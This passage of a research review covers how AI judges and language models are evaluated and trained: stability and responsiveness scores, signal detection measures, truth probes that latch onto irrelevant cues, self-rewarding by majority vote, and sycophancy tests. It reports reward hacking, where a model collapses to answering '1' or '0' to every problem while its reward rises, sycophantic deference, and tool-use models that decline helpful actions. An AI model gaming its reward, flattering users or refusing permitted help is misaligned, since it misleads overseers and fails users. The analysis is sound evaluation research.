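Chen and colleagues also prove that S and R are independent, meaning that for any two values between 0 and 1, some judge has exactly those scores. They construct a judge that repeats its original verdict with probability *s* after an irrelevant edit and switches with probability *r* after a relevant one.

To follow this recipe, the judge must have access to both the type of edit and its own verdict on the original item. A real judge is usually given only the text of the current item, so it has to consider the evidence to tell whether an edit is relevant, unless other cues reveal the type of edit or the judge has memorized the test. The proof shows that the definitions allow any R at a given S, so a high S doesn't guarantee any particular R. It doesn't show that real models are spread evenly across the possible combinations of S and R. Among models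 that ignore the evidence in the way described above, S determines R exactly.

Chen and colleagues also predict that remedies for instability, such as taking a majority vote over several answers, will raise S without changing R. They did not test this, and it doesn't follow from the proof. In the toy example, suppose the careful reader answers each version three times, with independent mistakes, and gives the majority answer. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 99.3%, and both S and R rise from 0.905 to 0.986. For the model that says yes 70% of the time at random, the same vote raises S from 0.58 to 0.66 and lowers R from 0.42 to 0.34. Voting therefore makes this second model look more reliable, although it still ignores the evidence.

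### Cut-offs and the S–R curve

Many models can give a graded answer, such as a probability of a clot, which the evaluator turns into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off. The cut-off affects both scores. Suppose a model tends to give higher probabilities when the scan shows a clot, but with enough random error that its probabilities for scans with and without a clot overlap. The table shows how one such model's scores change as the evaluator raises the cut-off, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from version to version.

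| Cut-off | Says yes when there is a clot | Says yes when there is no clot | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 84% | 16% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Strict | 31% | 0.6% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Very strict | 16% | 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The evaluator has changed only the cut-off, which is how sure the model must be for its answer to count as a yes. With a very strict cut-off, almost every answer counts as a no, so the model scores higher on stability (S) and much lower on responsiveness (R). If H is the share of yes answers when there is a clot and F the share when there isn't, then under these assumptions S + R − 1 = (H − F)². This value also falls from 0.47 to 0.02 as the cut-off rises, so combining the two scores doesn't solve the problem.

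A comparison of R at the models' default settings can therefore favor the worse model. Chen and colleagues prove this with two judges. The first changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit, so S + R = 1 at every cut-off. The second has a slightly higher S at every value of R, so it is the better judge. But if the default cut-offs give the first judge an R of 0.9 and the second an R of 0.1, a reader who saw only R would choose the first.

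The solution is to plot S against R for every cut-off, or to compare models at the same S. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade, applied the cut-offs themselves, and compared R at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, their seven judges averaged an S of 0.945 and an R of 0.319. The matching was approximate because some judges used few distinct grades. One had only two usable cut-offs, and S at the chosen cut-offs ranged from 0.906 to 0.979.

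### Signal detection theory

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone in noise. It is a standard way to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Paying the listener for every tone they report makes them say yes more often but doesn't improve their hearing.

The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which tends to be greater when the signal is present, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without the signal, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the hit rate (the share of yes answers when the signal is present) and F the false-alarm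 rate (the share when it is absent), then

*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

*c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A positive *c* means that the observer is reluctant to say yes. For the model in the last table, the moderate cut-off gives *z*(0.84) = 1 and *z*(0.16) = −1, so *d*′ is 2 and *c* is 0. At the strict cut-off the two values are −0.5 and −2.5, so *d*′ is still 2 but *c* has risen to 1.5. Sensitivity stays the same while S and R both move.

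A model that always answers yes has hit and false-alarm rates of 100%, so its *d*′ is zero and its *c* is strongly negative. (Researchers add a small correction to the counts because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%.) A model that always answers no also has a *d*′ of zero, but its *c* is strongly positive. S and R are identical for these two models, but the criterion *c* shows which answer each one favors.

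Measuring both also helps explain what an instruction does. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that changing the standing instructions given to 13 models mostly affected their willingness to refuse requests. The changes had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones.

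The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally with and without the signal. Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* on three small models answering factual questions. The evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer, and it varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 test conditions. When the variation is unequal, *d*′ can change even though only the threshold has moved.

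One alternative is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the signal than to one without it. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming that scores follow a bell curve. But as Cacioli points out, it doesn't show where a model's threshold is, and two models with the same AUC may need opposite corrections.

Graded scores can also reveal sensitivity in a model whose final answers hardly vary. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognize text written by AI, calculated *d*′ from how strongly each model favored one answer over the other. A model could therefore label almost every text as human-written and still show sensitivity, by favoring that answer less strongly for the AI texts.

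### Deciding whether to act

An AI agent, such as a model that can search the web or run programs, has to decide when to use a tool. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these decisions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that two small models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on the tool-use benchmark When2Call. But one rarely called a tool even when it should have, while the other called one most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

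To separate sensitivity from the criterion, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical tools and put them to 44 open models. In one set of four questions, a room is either very dry or dangerously wet, a person uses either a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier, and the model must say whether the choice is wise. Each tool is right for only one of the rooms, so the model must consider the room's condition as well as what the tool does.

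Each question has an evidence score, which is the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. If *v* is the starting state, with 0 as normal, and *m* is the effect of the tool, then

score = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

A very dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, so the score is 2 − 0 = 2. The dehumidifier removes 3, which takes the room to −5 and gives a score of 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

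Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(score − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. A model with a positive τ answers yes less often than it should.

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not to its size, so their actual answers looked more like a step than a smooth curve. Among the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, the median share of yes answers was 14%, 17% and 13% for scores of −3, −2 and −1. It jumped to 40% at zero and was 43%, 52% and 46% for scores of 1, 2 and 3. No model said yes reliably more often at 3 than at 1.

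Because the right answer is yes for every positive score, a model can ignore the score's size and still be correct. But if the models' errors came from weak evidence, as signal detection theory assumes, the models should have made fewer errors when the tool helped more. Instead, the median model turned down about half of the helpful tools however much they helped. The flat pattern also makes τ hard to interpret. For 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached 50%, so estimating τ requires extending the curve beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the models' ranking by it.

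Errors in the evidence scores may have hidden some effect of size. Language models rated each tool's strength on a three-level scale, and a different model chose the same level for only 67% of a sample of 150 tools. But the two ratings never differed by more than one level, so such errors should shrink the difference between scores of 1 and 3 without removing it.

The position of the step is less certain. All the questions with a score of zero involve a slight overshoot, such as an ice bath for someone who is only slightly hot. The models accepted these about as often as they accepted helpful actions. This may be a fault in the models, or the scoring rule may be too strict. The models usually said no when nothing was wrong to begin with.

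Eighteen of the 21 models had a positive τ. This can reflect caution about acting or a preference for the word "no". To find out which, Dong and colleagues gave 16 models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which "no" means the person should act. A preference for "no" raises τ on the ordinary question and lowers it on the reversed one, so averaging the two cancels this effect, as in Meyer and colleagues' formulas. Four models said no to both kinds of question, and their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word. The other twelve remained cautious after the correction.

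A cautious model can have a low R even if it distinguishes the two situations. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on pairs of questions with opposite right answers. It answered no to both questions in 189 of 354 pairs about physical tools, so its R on these pairs was at most 0.47. But in 69% of all the pairs, it leaned more towards yes on the question where yes was right, compared with 50% for a model whose answers didn't depend on the situation. On QuestBench, where the task is to judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, Qwen3-8B answered no to both versions in 187 of 288 pairs, yet leaned the right way in 92%.

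The researchers then retrained the model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activations they had shifted towards acting. This lowered the model's criterion. On QuestBench, its AUC barely changed but its *d*′ rose by 0.72, which can happen when the evidence varies more for one kind of question than for the other. Before retraining, the model had said no to both questions in 187 QuestBench pairs. It now told the two questions apart in 117 of those pairs and said yes to both in 59. On the tool questions, where its sensitivity was lower, it told the two questions apart in only 50 of the 189 pairs and said yes to both in 98.

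## Truth probes and training rewards built on consistency alone

A consistency score requires no answer key, so researchers can use it for training as well as testing. Training can then produce any solution that scores well, including one that ignores the evidence. This has happened with probes meant to detect truth in a model's internal activations and with language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves.

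### Contrast-consistent search

A language model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't spot. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid these problems by ignoring what the model says. They searched its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. To find it without labels marking which statements were true, they used the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

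Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and *x*⁻, the question followed by "No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two recordings is the final word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" recording from every "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No". A probe then converts each recording into a probability, *p*, that the text is true. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

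consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize it, just as a forecaster who always says 50% passes a negation check. The confidence loss rules this out because it is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is zero. The total loss is therefore zero only when the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other.

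The probe's answer is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and an average above 0.5 counts as a yes. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better result, though they also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels.

They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these constraints, and their results seemed to support this. Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much across prompts as the accuracy of the models' own answers. Probes trained on one task often worked on others that used different answer words. Those trained only on Amazon reviews, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", averaged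 71.8% across datasets.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weak because most of the other models were not misled, and the researchers saw similar behavior when the questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

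### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the constraints do not single out truth. Take any feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now define a probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). Substituting these values gives

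consistency loss = [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{*h*(*q*), 1 − *h*(*q*)}² = 0

The second line holds because *h*(*q*) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to the question is ½[*h*(*q*) + 1 − (1 − *h*(*q*))], which equals *h*(*q*). A probe that checks for an odd number of letters therefore does as well on this loss as one that detects truth.

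A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing a probe's two probabilities for a question with 1 minus their values reverses its answer to that question but doesn't change the consistency loss. The confidence loss doesn't change either, once a small correction makes it treat high and low probabilities alike. Reversing the answers to a chosen set of questions can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier with exactly the same loss.

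The loss is this permissive because the two texts in a pair have the same question and passage, if there is one, and differ only in the answer at the end. The loss adds up terms computed separately for each pair, so no term compares the probe's answers to two questions with different facts.

The theorems describe what the loss allows, which may differ from what training finds. A probe that is a weighted sum of activations can reach a low loss only for features that the model already represents in a suitable form. The feature it picks up from among these depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. That feature could still be truth in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to check.

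### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinion

In the first experiments, the probe had to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods that also needed no labels did this well, in line with the 2022 results. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to chance, 50%.

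The two simpler methods now predicted which word ended the prompt. CCS's results varied across 50 runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights, and many of the runs predicted the final word with 100% accuracy.

Real datasets rarely contain random words like "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then said, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and asked for the model's own view. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative. CCS also varied less between runs than before. With a version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

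Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, so we can't conclude that it had found Alice's beliefs instead of the model's.

Another experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she answered wrongly on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes remained accurate on other topics, so they hadn't failed to learn the task. The two simpler methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

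A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but the consistency loss did not select that information. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. In ordinary film reviews that may well be the sentiment, which would explain the good results of 2022.

One of the original results supports this explanation. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that drops both loss terms and takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one point less than that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later compared the two methods question by question and found that they gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, and very little from the consistency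 loss.

### Attempts to repair the method

Farquhar and colleagues describe several 2023 follow-ups to CCS. Roger built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, so a successful probe isn't unique. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. Fry and colleagues changed the loss and improved accuracy, but their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as the model's degree of belief.

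Adding more logical constraints could eliminate features like the final word, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate the model's own knowledge, because other people's beliefs can obey the same logic. If Alice's opinions are coherent, a feature that tracks them will satisfy any logical constraint that truth satisfies.

Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features would pass the consistency test, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many to pass, because representing the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Labels would avoid this problem, but nobody can supply them for questions that only the model can answer.

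Their experiments offer a check for any future method of this kind. Researchers can insert an irrelevant feature at random and measure how well the probe predicts it.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Training a whole language model on consistency has the same weakness. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, a program usually sets the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the correct answer with a vote. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

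There is a good reason to try this. The most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer, so the vote can teach the model something. But the average reward for a problem is just the share of attempts that agree with the majority:

average reward = (attempts that give the most common answer) / (all attempts)

If 20 of 32 attempts agree, the average reward is 20/32, or 0.625, whether or not they are right. The maximum is 1, and a model that answers "1" to every problem always earns it. So does a model that answers every problem correctly, and so does one that gives a different wrong answer to each problem but repeats it on every attempt. As with CCS, the objective doesn't compare answers to different problems, so a model earns full reward as long as it always gives the same answer when a problem is repeated.

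### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, on three sets of problems and tested it on recent competition problems outside the training data. At its best, the majority-vote reward roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, its best result matched the best result from training with correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers, and after 400 to 600 steps it peaked at about 75% of the final level which that training reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward, which was based only on agreement between answers, suddenly jumped, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

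After 1,200 steps, the model wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as the final answer to every problem. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it produced the word "espionage" and the answer 1, although the correct answer is 8. It also collapsed on one of the easier sets when trained for more than two passes through the data.

In milder cases, rewarding consistency can limit accuracy without destroying it. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, once using majority votes as the training signal and once using the correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy leveled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. In their main comparison on the same competition, majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%,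 while training on the correct answers to the test problems gave 62.7%.

Not every model gets the early gains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied majority-vote rewards to models from the Qwen and Llama families. Only the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. A Llama model did improve under the same reward after the researchers trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. It improved more if they had also trained it on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text.

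Their clearest example of collapse comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science problems. One problem asked how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to make a solution of a given concentration, and the model's reasoning correctly reached 68.4 g. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ and slowed by friction proportional to its speed, with constant *k*, and the reasoning correctly reached τ₀/*k*. Both times the model then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts had also ended in 0. Training had disconnected the final answer from the reasoning, which still depended on the problem.

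### Ways to prevent the collapse

The simplest defense is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and found that accuracy on them peaked at almost the same step as accuracy on the test sets. A small answer key is therefore enough to choose a stopping point, although training then requires some labels.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify without an answer key by how often the model's attempts agreed. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it reached about the same level as when training on the whole set with correct answers. The reward was soon close to its maximum, so the model may have had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. They say a collapse could still occur with longer training.

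Neither of these remedies changes the reward, so a constant answer would still earn the maximum. Fixed labels prevent this. If researchers record the original model's majority answers before training and never update them, a model that answers "1" to everything loses the reward whenever the recorded answer is different. Shafayat and colleagues found that training with such labels was stable and about as effective as training with a new majority vote at every step.

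Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, instead use the majority answer to a reworded problem as the label for the original, and vice versa. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this method scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting and 87.3% for training with correct answers. On the 2024 competition problems, however, it scored 15.1%, below both ordinary majority voting (15.8%) and training with correct answers (17.2%).

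Zhang and colleagues argue that using two versions of a problem makes trivial solutions harder to reach, and their training runs were stable. But rewording a problem shouldn't change its answer, so a model that answers "1" to both versions still earns the full reward. They also tried taking labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. This delays the feedback between the model and its labels, but if the model kept giving the same answer to every problem, the copy would eventually give it too.

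Other researchers have tried to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), notes that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Its method checks whether each step of a solution makes its own final answer more likely than the answers from other attempts. The model tended to settle on its answer early in correct solutions and to waver in incorrect ones. But a model that was certain of 0 from the first step would also get full marks on this check, so any protection against this has to come from a separate bonus for varied reasoning.

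Yang and colleagues address the lack of variety by giving less weight to problems on which the model's attempts produce very few different answers. With their full method, which also weights votes by the model's confidence, accuracy on the 2024 competition rose only from 22.1% to 23.5%. Unfortunately, the penalty also reduces the weight of problems on which the attempts agree because the model has learned the right answer.

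### Why majority votes often work anyway

Training a model on its own majority votes can correct wrong majorities. This is surprising because, on any single problem, the vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from resampling the unchanged model.

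Their explanation is that a model learns from many problems at once. Each step in these runs combined 256 problems into one update to the model's parameters. At batch sizes like this, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong labels depends mainly on whether their errors add up or cancel out.

Each problem's contribution to the update is a vector, meaning that it has a length and a direction. For *B* vectors with typical length *s* and average alignment ρ,

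(length of the sum)² = *Bs*²[1 + (*B* − 1)ρ]

If the vectors point in unrelated directions, ρ is zero and the length of their sum grows only as the square root of *B*, but if they share a direction, it eventually grows in proportion to *B*. In the untrained model, the contributions from correct labels had a ρ of about 0.02. With 256 problems, their sum is about 2.5 times as long as it would be if they were unrelated. The errors introduced by wrong votes had a ρ of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards would produce, so they mostly cancel while the useful part of the update accumulates.

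Wilson and colleagues checked this in five models by comparing the average update from majority votes with the average update from correct labels. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two was within error of 1, meaning they pointed in the same direction.

They also deliberately reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random, which left the update's direction unchanged. But when they reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Wrong labels with a common pattern can ruin the training even when a larger number of unrelated mistakes would be harmless.

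This may explain why early success doesn't prevent a later collapse. Once a model starts giving the same answer to many different problems, its wrong labels share a pattern and may no longer cancel out. Wilson and colleagues did not follow training that far. Their runs lasted 20 steps, and the randomness of the model's output began to rise sharply after step 15. Errors from different steps also tended slightly to point in the same direction.

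Even within those 20 steps, training with correct labels did better than training with majority votes. On the 500 MATH-500 problems, the share with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. The analysis also gives reason to doubt fixed labels, because answers recorded from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered much less of the useful update.

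### How the two failures differ

A probe that has learned to detect "Banana" responds to the wrong part of its input. Replacing a glowing review with a scathing one would not change the probe's answer if the final word stayed the same, but replacing "Banana" with "Shed" in the same review would reverse it. A collapsed model's final answer doesn't depend on the input at all. It is 0 for the sucrose problem, the wheel problem and any other problem.

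A paraphrase test would miss the collapsed model, and would catch the probe only if one of the edits changed the final word. Changing the evidence would reveal both failures. For Qwen2.5-3B, an evaluator could also find the fault by reading the reasoning, where the correct answers still appear. Reading the reasoning would not help with the model that answered "espionage", because its reasoning had disappeared by then.

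## Models that resist pressure and also resist evidence

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Evaluators usually measure it with a challenge test, in which a user disputes a correct answer by saying something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The flip rate is the share of these answers that the model abandons, and a lower rate is supposed to be better. Evaluators run similar tests on models that diagnose from medical images and on AI judges.

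The user's doubt adds no information about the question, so the flip rate equals 1 − S, and a model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score of zero. Only challenges that contain evidence, such as a corrected scan report, can distinguish this model from one that considers new information.

### Users, experts and lookup tools

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models defer to users in particular or to any claim in the prompt. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a claim that the answer was the wrong option another model had rated most likely. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, or a more credible source such as an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

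The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy, the models followed sources with higher accuracy more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly.

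If models agreed with users in order to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, although a separate check confirmed that the models understood the instruction. This suggests that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. But a model that learned from human raters to agree could also keep doing so when no human is watching.

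The next comparison included cases where changing the answer would help. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or the source proposed the correct one.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead. But Opus 5 also ignored most suggestions from credible sources. It distinguished less between the two kinds of speaker, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

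Sonnet 5's 98% isn't clearly a good result either. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so a 98% average means it accepted at least about 96% of the wrong answers from credible sources. Opus 5's 27% could mean that it accepted about half of the corrections and none of the errors, or about a quarter of each. The model has no answer key, so Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time. By that standard, a reliable expert deserves some weight even when wrong. How much depends on how sure the model had reason to be in its own answer, which these percentages don't measure.

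The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions that mentioned only the user and, in two open models, with a method that shifts internal activations. The models then adopted the user's suggestions less often, but they also adopted the credible source's less often. The sizes of the two drops correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

Initial confidence could also explain the difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A model that is more confident in its first answer will be less likely to change it for anyone, so resistance to users and resistance to experts would correlate even if they shared no mechanism. Shapira and colleagues reply that the mitigation tests compare each model with itself, which holds its initial confidence fixed. This answers most of the objection, though an instruction to resist users could make a model hold its answers more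 firmly. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that starts at 78% and 98% can fall much further on both measures than one that starts at 21% and 27%. This alone could make the drops correlate.

A more direct test is to disable part of what produces sycophancy and see what else changes. Shapira and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting selected weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. Let ℓ be the loss on a sycophantic reply, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that reply. Removing a weight *w* then changes the loss by roughly

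change in ℓ ≈ −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

The researchers first protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then removed 1,000 weights out of billions, choosing the unprotected ones whose removal should raise this loss the most. None of the examples they used to choose the weights involved an outside source. The pruned models were less sycophantic, even on new questions and with new wordings, and their general abilities barely changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

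When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. The overlap was 70 to 85% when they instead used new examples of sycophancy. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

### Training models to resist pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured what happens to both behaviors when developers train against sycophancy. They define two rates:

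unsupported yielding = (right answers that the model abandons under pressure) / (all answers that were right at first)

rational updating = (wrong answers that the model corrects after seeing evidence) / (all answers that were wrong at first)

The first is 1 − S on the questions the model initially answered correctly. The second is a version of R that also requires the new answer to be right. A model that never changes its answer scores zero on both.

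The test has four conditions. In the baseline, the model answers the question and gets no reply. In the pressure condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the evidence condition, the model receives a reference note that supports the correct answer, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. In the last condition, the user presents the same note as their own claim, beginning with "I think".

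Before any training, four small open models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after seeing the note, averaged over four question sets. The correction rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the note was worded as the user's claim. A tendency to please the user would have raised it.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One version of the training taught them to keep correct answers under pressure, another taught them to update when they saw evidence, and a joint version taught both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

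| Question set | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
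| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure cut yielding by 32.9 points, which a sycophancy test would report as a success. It also cut rational updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Before training, the model had abandoned about 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected about 80% of its wrong ones after reading the note, so it changed its answer after almost any reply. Training made it hold on to its answers more often, whether or not the reply contained evidence. Stability rose by less than responsiveness fell, so S + R − 1 dropped by about 0.21. With joint training it rose by about 0.27. (These sums are only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different questions, those the model got right at first and those it got wrong.)

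Training only on updating could cause the opposite problem. On AQuA, this training raised Llama-3.1's updating in response to a note by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding to pressure by 11.7 points.

The trade-off didn't always occur. Training against pressure alone improved all three rates for Llama-3.1 on PopQA and for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. For the two Llama models and Google's Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 9 of 12 combinations of model and question set, but this includes small losses such as the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, yielded to pressure the least before training, and training against pressure made it yield more on all four question sets. The researchers count these results as training failures, not trade-offs.

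Joint training reduced the problem, but trade-offs remained in 7 of 16 combinations, three of them for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, joint training achieved most of the same reduction in yielding with no loss of updating, which shows that the large loss was avoidable.

### What a flip rate leaves out

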